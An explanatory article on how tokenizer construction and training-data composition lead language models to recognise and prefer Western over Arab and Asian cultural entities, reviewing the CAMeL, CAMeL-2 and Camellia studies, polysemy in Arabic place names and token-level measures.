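# How Training Data and Tokenizers Make Language Models Treat Cultures Unevenly

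## How a tokenizer is built and where word frequency enters

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a chatbot writes its answers by choosing these pieces one at a time. Such models show *cultural asymmetry*, a systematic difference in how well or how readily they handle material from different cultures. For example, a model might recognize the name of a French cheese but mistake the name of an equally common Egyptian dish for an ordinary noun, or it might give everyone in a story an English name when the request mentioned no country. *Cultural entities* are the names, dishes, places and clubs that people associate with a particular culture.

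The first possible cause of uneven treatment is the text a model learns from, because much more of it concerns some cultures than others. Another is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. Word frequency matters to both, so their effects are hard to tell apart in a finished model.

The pieces are called *tokens*. A token is often a word or part of a word, and the *vocabulary* is the fixed list of tokens that the tokenizer can produce. Each token in the vocabulary has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "dogs" to show why it matters how a word is split. If the tokenizer splits it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog", but it has to get the plural from the combination.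 If "dogs" has its own entry, a single vector represents both the meaning of "dog" and the plural.

Developers build the tokenizer first and then keep it fixed. In *pretraining*, the long phase that follows, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model may be samples of the same collection, but they need not be.

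### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for most accented Latin letters and for Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic letters, and three for most characters in Thai, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the scripts of India. The word for tea takes three bytes in English, four in Turkish (çay), six in Russian (чай) and Arabic (شاي), and nine in Hindi (चाय). The Chinese word takes only three because it is a single character (茶).

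Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the commonest way to build a vocabulary. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a method of data compression, and Rico Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to machine translation in 2016. In the version that starts from bytes, it runs as follows:

1. Put the 256 possible bytes into the vocabulary and cut every word of the tokenizer's training text into bytes.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs.
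3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token everywhere it occurs, and add that token to the vocabulary.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the vocabulary has reached the size the developers chose.

Suppose the training text contains "tea" 60 times, "ten" 20 times and "çay" 10 times, and the tokenizer can add three new tokens. The most frequent pair is "t" and "e", which occurs 80 times across the two English words, so it is merged first. The columns on the right show how many tokens each word needs after each merge.

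| Merge | Winning pair | Count | New token | tea | ten | çay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | t + e | 80 | te | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | te + a | 60 | tea | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | te + n | 20 | ten | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Each English word ends up as one token. "Çay" stays at four byte tokens, two of them for the letter "ç", because none of its pairs occurs more than 10 times and merging reaches its limit before it gets to them. Three further merges would have made it a single token too. Real tokenizers also have limited vocabularies, ranging from 259 to more than 256,000 entries among those that Altıntaş and colleagues compare.

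"Ten" is only twice as frequent as "çay", yet it needed just one merge of its own because the tokenizer had already merged "t" and "e" for "tea". Words that share letter sequences with frequent words need fewer new merges. A language with little text in the tokenizer's corpus has fewer of these frequent words.

The tokenizer splits new text by applying its merges in the order it learned them. "Steam" becomes "s", "tea" and "m", a split unrelated to the word's meaning. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) objects that token boundaries often reflect such statistical accidents, and that frequent forms crowd out rare words and languages with little text.

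Like BPE, WordPiece merges pairs, but it picks the merge that most raises the likelihood of the training text. Unigram starts with a very large set of candidate pieces and discards those whose removal least lowers the text's likelihood under a simple statistical model. In all three methods, the final vocabulary depends largely on how often pieces appear in the training text.

Before any counting starts, most tokenizers also split the text into chunks, typically at spaces and punctuation. This step is called pretokenization, and no merge may cross a chunk boundary. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer that splits at spaces therefore cannot give "New York" a single token, however often it occurs. This limit affects cultures whose names and dishes are usually written as two words more often than cultures that write them as one.

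### How to measure the pieces

*Fertility* is the average number of tokens per word:

$$\text{fertility} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of words}}$$

Fertility in the toy corpus is 1 for English and 4 for Turkish. It is hard to compare between real languages because a word can hold different amounts of meaning in different languages. Turkish *evlerimizden* is one word and its English translation, "from our houses", is three, while Chinese and Thai do not mark word boundaries. Alqahtani and colleagues also note that fertility correlates only weakly with model performance.

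The *token premium* avoids the trouble with words by comparing translations of the same text:

$$\text{token premium of language } L = \frac{\text{tokens for a text in } L}{\text{tokens for its translation in the reference language}}$$

The reference language is usually English. Before any merging, "çay" was four bytes and "tea" was three, so "çay" had a premium of 1.33. After the three merges, its premium is 4. The encoding put Turkish at a small disadvantage, and word frequency then tripled the premium.

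Two more quantities describe the texts themselves. A language's *tokenizer share* is its part of the text used to build the tokenizer, and its *model-data share* is its part of the text used to train the model:

$$\text{share of } L = \frac{\text{bytes of text in } L}{\text{bytes of text in all languages}}$$

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, use the same pair of quantities and stress that they can differ. A language's share of the corpus also depends slightly on whether it is measured in words or bytes. Turkish makes up 11% of the words in the toy corpus but 14% of the bytes, because its one word takes up more bytes than average.

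The remaining measure concerns the model's predictions. A model that predicts well gives high probability to the text that actually follows, and the usual score is the average surprise per token, the negative logarithm of that probability. But if two models have different tokenizers, their tokens are different things and the averages mean little side by side. *Bits per byte* therefore divides the total surprise by the length of the original text in bytes:

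$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $B$ is the number of UTF-8 bytes in the text, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to token $t_i$ given the tokens before it. A lower score is better. Suppose one model has a single token for "çay" and gives it a probability of 1/16, which is 4 bits of surprise. Another splits the word into four tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, which is 1 bit each and 4 bits in total. Per token, the second model looks four times better. The word is four bytes long, so per byte both models correctly score 1.0, because they gave the word the same probability.

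Comparisons between languages need more care. If a model also gives "tea" a probability of 1/16, English scores 4/3, or 1.33, bits per byte and looks worse than Turkish only because "tea" is a byte shorter. Meister and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting bits per sentence on texts that have the same sentences in every language. They also warn that the byte count has to come from the original text, since some tokenizers normalise characters (storing "ç" as "c" plus a separate cedilla, for instance) and so change the length.

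### How unequal the text is

Many training corpora derive from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes archives of the public web. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl estimates each language's share by running an automatic detector on the HTML pages and counting each page under its main language (Common Crawl, 2024). *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English accounted for 40.58% of pages in July 2026, Turkish for 1.35%, Persian for 0.70% and Arabic for 0.65%.

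Many languages have very small shares of the crawled text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists shares for 30 languages in an earlier crawl of the same year. German (5.98%), Japanese (5.72%) and Chinese (4.99%) have far smaller shares than English, while Khmer has 0.009%, Tigrinya 0.001%, and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, 0.0001%. The language detector probably misses some pages in non-Latin scripts, so the true shares for Khmer, Tigrinya and Dzongkha may be higher, but they would almost certainly still be very small.

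Languages with few speakers have few web pages, which would explain part of the gap. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two shares.

| Language | Pages (%) | Speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
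| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English has about 13 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. Japanese and German have even more per speaker than English, so the imbalance does not favor English alone.

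How dominant English looks on the web depends heavily on what one counts. Mortazavi and colleagues also cite W3Techs, a web survey that finds English on 49.6% of websites. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), 35.9% of the Common Crawl pages eligible for the analysis in August 2026 were in English only, and another 25.0% mixed English with another language. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates that English accounts for about 20% of all web pages, Chinese for 19% and Arabic for 3.65%. If that estimate is roughly right, English makes up a considerably larger share of the crawl than of the web. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always had a bias towards English.

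Developers filter the crawl and mix it with other material before training a model on it. Meister and colleagues trained their model on 36.9% English web text and 33.4% text in thirty other languages. The rest was mathematics and code. Russian made up 18.1% of the whole mixture and Arabic 0.7%.

A larger difficulty is that people from many cultures write in the same language. English pages cover Indian weddings and Nigerian football, and Arabic pages come from some twenty countries. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in two widely used web corpora, using clues in the web address, and labeled 25.61% of them. Where pages declared their own region, only 41.4% of even the highest-confidence labels matched it. For most training text, then, nobody can say precisely how much comes from a given country, and language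 shares are a rough stand-in for what matters more, which is how often a particular culture's names and things appear in the training text.

### Two routes and three effects

How often a word appears in text affects a model's behaviour in two ways. One is through the tokenizer, which gives frequent strings their own vocabulary entries and splits the rest into fragments. "Tea" has its own vector, and every occurrence of the token trains it. The word "çay" is split into four tokens that also appear in many other words. The first byte of "ç" is also the first byte of "é", "ü" and "ñ", so its vector can't encode anything specific to tea, and the model must identify the word from the sequence of tokens.

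Word frequency also affects what a model learns independently of the tokenizer. If the training text contains "tea" 60 times and "çay" 10 times, the model has 60 contexts from which to learn that people drink tea hot and offer it to guests, but only 10 from which to learn the same about çay. This difference would remain even if each word were a single token.

The same words tend to be rare in the tokenizer's training text and the model's, so the two texts usually affect the model in the same direction. Burkert and colleagues find that translation quality into and out of a language rises with the logarithm of its Common Crawl share, with a correlation of 0.86. That correlation would look much the same whether training data or the tokenizer mattered more, because a language with many pages in the crawl will normally have had a large share of the tokenizer's training text too.

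Developers often reuse a tokenizer that someone else built. Meta's OPT models, for example, use the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2, as Altıntaş and colleagues report. The vocabulary can then reflect the word frequencies of a text quite unlike the one the model trains on.

The question "tokenizer or data?" is badly posed because the tokenizer is itself partly a product of data. Suppose "çay" occurs 100 times in the toy corpus instead of 10, while BPE, the bytes and the limit of three merges stay the same. Its pairs are now more frequent than "t" and "e" in every round, so "çay" becomes one token and the English words stay at three each, even though the two tokenizers have identical settings. Altıntaş and colleagues give a more everyday example. A tokenizer built on ordinary web pages may have an entry for the typo "teh", but one built on carefully edited text probably will not.

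It helps to write a model's behaviour as $Y(D, S, M)$, where $D$ is the tokenizer's design (its algorithm, its size, the way it encodes text), $S$ the text used to build it and $M$ the text used to train the model. $Y$ can be any measured outcome, such as accuracy on Turkish dishes. Each of the three effects changes one of these and holds the others fixed, with a prime marking the changed item:

$$\text{tokenizer design effect} = Y(D', S, M) - Y(D, S, M)$$

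$$\text{tokenizer-data effect} = Y(D, S', M) - Y(D, S, M)$$

$$\text{data-composition effect} = Y(D, S, M') - Y(D, S, M)$$

Allowing six merges instead of three changes the design, $D$. Adding Turkish to the tokenizer's corpus changes $S$, and adding it to the model's corpus while keeping the old vocabulary changes $M$. Replacing one ready-made tokenizer with another usually changes both $D$ and $S$, so the experiment measures their combined effect.

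The three effects are not necessarily additive. A token for "çay" doesn't help a model whose training text never contains the word, because training then adds no information about tea to the token's vector. The same tokenizer change can therefore help in one training run and have no effect in another.

### Four forms of asymmetry

The outcome $Y$ also needs pinning down, because "treats cultures unevenly" covers several different things.

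*Recognition* is the ability to tell what an item is, such as picking out a place name in a sentence or answering a question about a dish, and researchers score it as accuracy. Having one token for a whole word does not guarantee recognition, because an Arabic adjective that is also the name of a village has the same token in both uses.

A model can recognise two items equally well and still favour one of them, which is called *preference*. The usual test takes a sentence with a gap that either item would fit and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The tokenizer affects this measurement because the probability of a word split into four tokens is the product of four probabilities. Which item scores higher can depend on whether one compares those products directly or averages over tokens first.

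*Generation* concerns what a model produces when it isn't given options to choose from. Researchers ask it for something like a recipe or a character's name and count how often an item appears across many answers. An item can score fairly well in a gap-filling test but rarely appear in open writing, where it competes with everything else the model might produce.

*Cost* is the number of tokens that the same content takes. Commercial providers commonly charge by the token, and Meister and colleagues cite earlier work that found large differences between languages in what users pay. A longer token sequence also needs more computation and uses up more of the limited number of tokens that a model can process at once. Measuring cost requires only the tokenizer and a translated text, whereas measuring the other forms requires a model. Adding more Turkish to the model's training text may improve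 how well it recognises Turkish dishes, but "çay" will still take four tokens unless the tokenizer changes.

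## Arab and Western names, foods and places in Arabic text

Researchers working with Arabic text have measured which cultural entities language models prefer and how well they recognize them, and have tried to trace the results to word frequency and the tokenizer. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) started this work in *Having Beer after Prayer?* with CAMeL, a set of 20,368 Arab and Western cultural entities and 628 Arabic sentences to put them in. The sentences come from Twitter/X, with a blank replacing the name, dish or place that the user mentioned. In 250 of them, only an Arab entity makes sense, for example because the writer has just praised their own Arab cooking. In the other 378, either an Arab or a Western entity would fit.

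The 16 models tested gave Western entities a higher probability than Arab ones in roughly 40 to 60% of comparisons, even in sentences about Arab life. The rate was about the same in neutral sentences. Models trained only on Arabic mostly had slightly lower rates than multilingual ones, but their rates were still high.

Naous and colleagues suspected that the training text was causing models to favour Western entities. They built a simple statistical model from each of six Arabic corpora. Each model predicts a word by counting what followed the previous three words in its corpus. The model built from Arabic Wikipedia favoured Western entities most, and the ones built from local news and tweets favoured them least. The method was the same each time, so the difference must come from the composition of the text, although these models are far simpler than a large language model.

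### CAMeL-2 and the Cultural Bias Score

CAMeL is entirely in Arabic, so it can't show whether a model knows nothing about a dish or only fails to recognize it in Arabic text. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, therefore built CAMeL-2, which has every entity and text in both Arabic and English. It contains 58,086 entities, of which 35,200 are locations. Its 367 texts are the 250 sentences about Arab life from CAMeL and 117 longer posts that mention the entity less directly. Naous and Xu took the English forms of 88% of the entities from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For the rest, they looked up the spelling people use, such as "Mdhilla" for a Tunisian football club whose name could equally be written "Mzilla".

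They measure preference with the *Cultural Bias Score* (CBS) from the earlier study. For one Arab entity $a$, it is the share of comparisons that a Western entity wins:

$$\text{CBS}(a) = \frac{1}{K \times M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{P(b_j \mid c_k) > P(a \mid c_k)\}$$

Here $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are sentences with a gap, $b_1,\dots,b_M$ are Western entities of the same type, and $P$ is the probability the model gives to an entity in the gap. The term in braces counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the Arab entity is majboos, a Gulf rice dish, and a model gives these probabilities in two sentences about an Arab family's dinner:

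| Dish | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| majboos | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| lasagna | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| pizza | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| sloppy joe | 0.01% | 0.02% |

Lasagna beats majboos in two comparisons and pizza beats it in one, so Western dishes win three of the six comparisons and the score is 50%. The margin of a win doesn't affect the score. For each type of entity, Naous and Xu averaged these scores over 50 Arab entities, each compared with 50 Western ones.

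Only Arab entities fit these sentences, so an ideal model would score close to 0%, while a model that ranked entities at random would score about 50%. The scores of 40 to 60% in the CAMeL study are therefore better evidence that models failed to use the Arab context than that they favoured Western entities. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) criticises Naous and Xu for giving examples of cultural bias without a concrete definition. A definition would help here because "bias" could mean either favouring Western entities or failing to use the context.

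The score also depends on how it treats entities that span several tokens. Suppose "lasagna" is one token with a probability of 0.01, while "majboos" takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.002, 0.5 and 0.9. The later tokens are easy to predict given the first. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.0009, so lasagna scores higher. Averaging them gives 0.47, so majboos scores higher. Averaging their logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.097, which also puts majboos ahead. In the CAMeL study, Naous and colleagues averaged over the tokens. Naous and Xu reuse the score and don't state a different rule.

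One of Naous and Xu's main results is that models scored lower in English than in Arabic in nearly every category, falling to 15–30% for names and locations. Food and drink were the exception, with high scores in both languages. Naous and Xu conclude that models adapt better to Arab settings when working in English. They may be right, but averaging token probabilities could produce part of this pattern. An English-heavy vocabulary is likely to split "Majboos" into more pieces than "Lasagna", and extra pieces raise an entity's average. Arab entities would then gain an advantage in English that they don't have in Arabic. Multiplying the same probabilities instead of averaging them would show how much of the improvement is real.

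### Where models trail on Arab entities

The recognition tests avoid this problem because the model has to find an entity that is already in the text. For models that generate text, Naous and Xu used *extractive question answering*, in which they inserted an entity into a post and asked the model to identify it, for example by naming the food dish mentioned. Each entity appeared in about 15 posts. For older models that label words instead of writing answers, they used *named entity recognition*, in which the model marks the words that form a name, place or dish. They scored this with F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of entities the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

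The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and F1 gaps for XLM-R, an older multilingual model. Each gap is the Western score minus the Arab score, so a positive gap means the model did better on Western entities.

| Entity type | Llama, Arab entities in Arabic | Llama, Western entities in Arabic | Llama gap, Arabic | Llama gap, English | XLM-R gap, Arabic | XLM-R gap, English |
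|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 80.7 | 95.6 | 14.9 | 1.3 | 27.3 | 6.2 |
| Female names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 14.0 | −0.7 | 20.4 | −1.5 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 10.4 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Male names | 75.5 | 76.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.9 | −0.9 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 9.8 | −1.1 |
| Religious places | 82.5 | 83.0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Authors | 92.6 | 90.3 | −2.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
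| Beverages | 82.7 | 78.2 | −4.5 | −1.4 | 9.8 | −2.3 |

On average, the models recognise Western entities better than Arab ones in Arabic text, but the gap varies by category and model. Llama's gap comes almost entirely from locations, female names and sports clubs. It does about equally well on Arab and Western food, male names and religious places, and better on Arab authors and beverages. XLM-R does worse on Arab entities in every category, though only slightly for authors and religious places.

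The gaps mostly shrink in English. The same model handles "Matrooha" well in an English post, which suggests that its trouble with the Arabic spelling isn't simply ignorance of the place. But the English test is also easier. Llama finds 93 to 99.9% of the Arab entities in English, which leaves little room for a gap, and it may not need to know them to do so. In "My grandma makes the best Makloube", even a reader who has never heard of the dish could pick it out from the capital letter and the context.

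More Arabic training seems to help with some categories and not others. AceGPTv2-70B, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Arabic text, did better on Arab than on Western food, by 9.1 points, and sports clubs, by 5.9, reversing Llama's gaps. It still did worse on Arab than on Western locations, by 11.4 points, and female names, by 11.1. AceGPTv2 started from an earlier release than Llama 3.3 and its later training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added Arabic text. Still, the results suggest that more Arabic text alone doesn't remove the difficulty with place names.

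### Very frequent words and their other meanings

Naous and Xu first looked at how often each entity appears in training text. The models' developers don't publish that text, so the researchers counted occurrences in mC4, a public multilingual collection of web text with almost a billion lines of Arabic. They then grouped the entities by count, using powers of ten.

In Arabic, three large models did best on entities that occur between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. Accuracy was often lower for entities that occur fewer than ten times, as expected if models learn from examples, but it also fell for those that occur more than a million times. This second drop was much steeper in Arabic than in English. In the gap-filling test, bias scores were also highest for the most frequent Arab entities.

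An entity that looks extremely frequent in such a count may be rare but share its spelling with a common word, because the count includes every occurrence of the spelling, whatever it means. For example, the Arab village Djedida in CAMeL-2 is written جديدة, which is also the ordinary Arabic adjective for "new". If the word occurs two million times in a model's training data and one occurrence in 10,000 refers to the village, the village appears only 200 times.

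*Polysemy* is when one written word has several meanings. To test its effect, Naous and Xu looked up the 100 most frequent locations in each Arab country in Almaany, an online dictionary, to see which were also ordinary words. Most models identified close to 90% of the locations that had no other meaning, but even models with around 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% on those that were also ordinary words. Larger models did better on both groups.

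Llama's accuracy was also lower in countries with a larger share of ambiguous place names, falling to 40–60% where the share was high. The share varies because many places have names from languages people spoke before Arabic spread, such as Beirut, which comes from Phoenician and has no other meaning in Arabic, while others have plain Arabic names, such as Al-Hamraa, "the red". The Comoros, where place names come from Comorian, had the best results of any Arab country. The amount of training text can't easily explain this, since Arabic websites surely mention the Comoros less than Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

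The figure for Western places was around 90% for every country. Their names are written in Arabic by sound, so they rarely match an existing Arabic word. Part of the apparent preference for the West therefore arises because Western words are less ambiguous in Arabic.

English also has the advantage of capital letters. Naous and Xu sampled sentences containing the 100 most frequent names in each language and measured how evenly the words divided among nouns, adjectives, verbs and other parts of speech. They used entropy, which is 0 bits if a word always plays the same role and rises as its uses become more mixed. It was 0.80 bits for the Arabic names and 0.10 for the English ones. Ignoring capitals raised the English figure to 0.27. "Mark" and "mark" look different, and a tokenizer that preserves capitals also gives them different tokens. Arabic has no capitals, so a reader has to use the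 rest of the sentence to tell a name from an ordinary word.

Ambiguity can also cause trouble in English, where some of the Arab entities that models handled badly in the gap-filling test have a second meaning, such as the female name Asia. Western names that are ambiguous in Arabic would make a good test of whether polysemy is the cause. "Ben" in Arabic letters is بن, which also means "son of" or ground coffee, so if polysemy is the cause, models should find Ben harder to recognise than most Western names. Naous and Xu mention such cases as rare and leave them for later work.

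Polysemy doesn't obviously explain the results for personal names. Llama trails by 14 points on Arab women's names and by less than one on men's, yet many Arabic men's names are also adjectives, such as Karim ("generous") and Said ("happy"). The detailed polysemy analysis covers only locations.

### Words in other languages with the same script

Farsi, Urdu, Pashto and some varieties of Kurdish use forms of the Arabic script. Even an Arab place name with only one meaning in Arabic can therefore match a common word in one of these languages. Naous and Xu give the example of the Moroccan town Ouzanne, whose name they say also means "weight" in Farsi.

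They counted how often each Arab entity's spelling occurs in the mC4 text for these languages and Tajik. Tajik adds few matches, if any, because its speakers now write it mainly in Cyrillic. Accuracy fell as the count rose, most clearly for locations and food. Accuracy varied less for people's names, perhaps because a name like Fatima is also a name in Farsi and Urdu.

Farsi and Urdu have borrowed thousands of Arabic words, so a place name that matches a frequent Farsi word will often match a frequent Arabic word too. The analysis doesn't control for a name's frequency or number of meanings in Arabic, so it may partly measure the ambiguity within Arabic a second time. One could check this by comparing locations that are common words in Farsi with locations that aren't, using only names that have a single meaning and similar frequencies in Arabic.

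Experiments also suggest that sharing tokens between languages is useful. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained small models on pairs of languages, including English and Arabic. They used the same tokenizer to split the text the same way each time, and changed only whether a token found in both languages had one vocabulary entry or a separate one for each language. They then taught each model a reasoning task in English and tested it in Arabic, where guessing would score 33%.

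| Tokens that English and Arabic shared | Accuracy in Arabic (%) |
|---|---|
| All overlapping tokens | 61.3 |
| The half with the most similar meanings | 61.1 |
| The half with the least similar meanings | 49.4 |
| None | 32.9 |

Sharing tokens helped a good deal even when they had different meanings in the two languages, so sharing is not harmful in general. This doesn't contradict the finding about place names, because Kallini and colleagues measured whether a skill carried over from English, and a shared token can help with that while making a particular village harder to recognise. Their models' internal representations show how this might happen, because sharing a token pulled unrelated meanings together. In the model that shared only tokens with different meanings, the English and Arabic uses of those tokens ended up more alike than the uses of tokens that had the same meaning but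 separate entries.

### One token for two meanings

Naous and Xu's last analysis concerns the tokenizer. Their main example is *makloube*, a dish of rice, vegetables and usually meat that the cook turns upside down onto a plate. Its Arabic name, مقلوبة, also means "flipped". In their slides, a model reads a short text about a grandmother's makloube and has to extract the dish. It answers correctly in English, but in Arabic it answers "her kitchen". When they replace makloube with lasagna, the model answers correctly in both languages.

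If the tokenizer has a single token for مقلوبة, the model starts from the same vector whether the word names the dish maqluba or describes an overturned car. If most occurrences in the training text are the adjective, that vector will mainly represent "flipped". The later stages of the model then have to use the surrounding words to identify the dish, and sometimes they fail. A larger Arabic vocabulary gives more ordinary words their own token, so Naous and Xu expect it to create more cases like this.

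Their results fit this account. On Arab locations, models did worst when the whole name was one token, especially if that token was also an ordinary word. Their examples include Djedida, an ambiguous name that also means "new", and Yoboki, a village in Djibouti whose name has no other meaning in Arabic. Accuracy rose with the number of tokens in a name, and models had much less trouble with names of three or more tokens.

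They also compared models by the number of Arabic tokens in their vocabularies. Llama 3.3 has about 3,800. JAIS-13B, a bilingual Arabic and English model, has 43,000, and ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic, has 93,000. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies were the most accurate on single-token names, and accuracy dropped for models with very large ones.

Splitting a word doesn't separate its meanings, which is a problem for the explanation. A tokenizer that cuts مقلوبة into two pieces makes the same cut whether the word means "flipped" or names the dish, so the model gets the same two vectors and still has to rely on context. Because both meanings share a spelling, no ordinary tokenizer removes the ambiguity.

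The simplest explanation for why names with more tokens are easier is that they tend to have only one meaning. Byte-pair encoding gives whole-word tokens to frequent strings, as the toy corpus showed with "tea" and "çay", and the most frequent Arabic strings that are also village names are mostly everyday words. Rare names with no second meaning are split into several tokens. The number of tokens would then predict accuracy even if it had no effect of its own.

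For their token analysis, Naous and Xu labeled an entity ambiguous if any of its tokens matched an Arabic word with several uses. When the entity is a single token, this means the whole name is ambiguous, but when it has three, the label may only mean that one fragment looks like a word, while the full name has just one meaning. They report that the gap between ambiguous and unambiguous entities narrows as the number of tokens grows. Their definition would probably make it narrow anyway, because at higher token counts the ambiguous group contains fewer names that a reader could misunderstand.

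The tokenizer may still have an effect. When a word is a single token, the model starts from a vector that training has already shaped around the word's common meaning. When the word is split into several tokens, the model has to combine them and may rely more on context to do so. But comparing words by their number of tokens can't separate this effect from other differences between the words.

The comparison between vocabularies has similar problems. The main plot has only nine models, four that generate text and five that label it. They differ in architecture, size and the text used to build their tokenizers and train them, so all three terms of $Y(D, S, M)$ change at once. JAIS-13B has the largest Arabic vocabulary of the four generating models but less than a fifth as many parameters as Llama-3.3-70B, and Naous and Xu found that smaller models do worse on ambiguous names. AceGPTv1.5-13B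 is closer to JAIS in size, but its developers started from Llama 2 and extended the Arabic vocabulary, so it differs in other ways.

Accuracy on one-token names is also measured on a different list of names for each model, because a name that is one token for ARBERT may be three for Llama. Comparing the models on one fixed list, with matched frequencies and meanings, would be much more informative.

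The finding about polysemy is therefore the stronger one. Comparisons within Llama hold its tokenizer and training text fixed, and they show that ambiguous place names are much harder for it than unambiguous ones. The evidence that the tokenizer adds to the difficulty is only correlational. A proper test would compare two models with the same training text and architecture, only one of which has a token for مقلوبة. Researchers have since made causal estimates of roughly this kind for single words.

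### The same tests in nine Asian languages

The newest models in the Arabic study date from 2024, and current ones are considerably stronger. Accuracy on ambiguous names rose with model size, so the gaps have probably narrowed since, but this is an extrapolation. Some more recent Arabic work evaluates whole answers instead. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) introduces AraBehave, in which native speakers from five Arab regions rated six models' answers to 1,623 prompts for cultural appropriateness. Those ratings matter more to users than whether a model can identify a village name, but they don't show whether a single token with two meanings is a problem.

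In the closest follow-up, *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) applied the original method to nine other languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. They collected 19,530 entities and 2,173 texts with gaps, and tested Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba, Aya-expanse-32B and Google's Gemma3-27B.

In texts where only an Asian entity fits, the Cultural Bias Score was mostly between 30 and 40%, though it ranged from about 5% for food in Chinese and Urdu to nearly 75% for authors in Japanese and Vietnamese. As in Arabic, neutral texts gave only slightly higher scores, so the cultural setting had little effect on which entities the models favored. The averages aren't directly comparable with the higher 40–60% in CAMeL, because Camellia multiplies the probabilities of an entity's tokens, while CAMeL averages them.

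The scoring rule may also explain why models had lower scores in CAMeL when tested in English, but generally higher ones in Camellia, between 40 and 70%. Naous and colleagues suggest that English training text rarely mentions Asian entities. This is plausible, but romanised Asian names are also likely to take more tokens in English than familiar Western ones. Camellia's multiplication penalises every extra token, while CAMeL's scoring favours entities with more tokens, so each rule would push the English results in the direction that study found.

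The recognition test doesn't depend on either rule, and it also came out differently from the Arabic one. In most of the languages, models were better at extracting the *Asian* entities. Here a positive gap means better accuracy on the Asian ones:

| Language | Llama | Qwen | Aya | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 7.6 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| Korean | 9.7 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Hindi | 10.1 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 6.8 |
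| Chinese | −1.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| Urdu | −4.7 | −5.0 | 0.1 | 21.1 |
| Vietnamese | −13.5 | −14.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati follow the Hindi pattern, with gaps of 1.7 to 14.4 points in favour of Indian entities. Non-Western languages therefore don't all show worse recognition of local entities. Lacking capital letters doesn't automatically cause it either, since Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Hindi have none. Hindi also has many names that are everyday words, such as Asha ("hope"). This doesn't refute the polysemy explanation for Arabic, because Camellia didn't measure how many of its entities are ambiguous, but the explanation would be more convincing if someone found the same effect in Hindi.

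Urdu would be particularly useful for testing the effect of a shared script. Llama and Qwen both did worse on Pakistani than on Western entities in Urdu, as the Arabic results would suggest. But Gemma did 21 points better on the Pakistani ones, so the script alone doesn't make the problem inevitable.

Naous and colleagues also calculated the percentage of tokens in Llama's and Qwen's vocabularies that contain at least one character of each language's script, or for Vietnamese, one of its special accented letters. The model with the higher percentage for a language generally had the lower bias score. Qwen had both the higher percentage and the lower bias score in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, as did Llama in Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese. Both models had little or no coverage of Malayalam and Gujarati.

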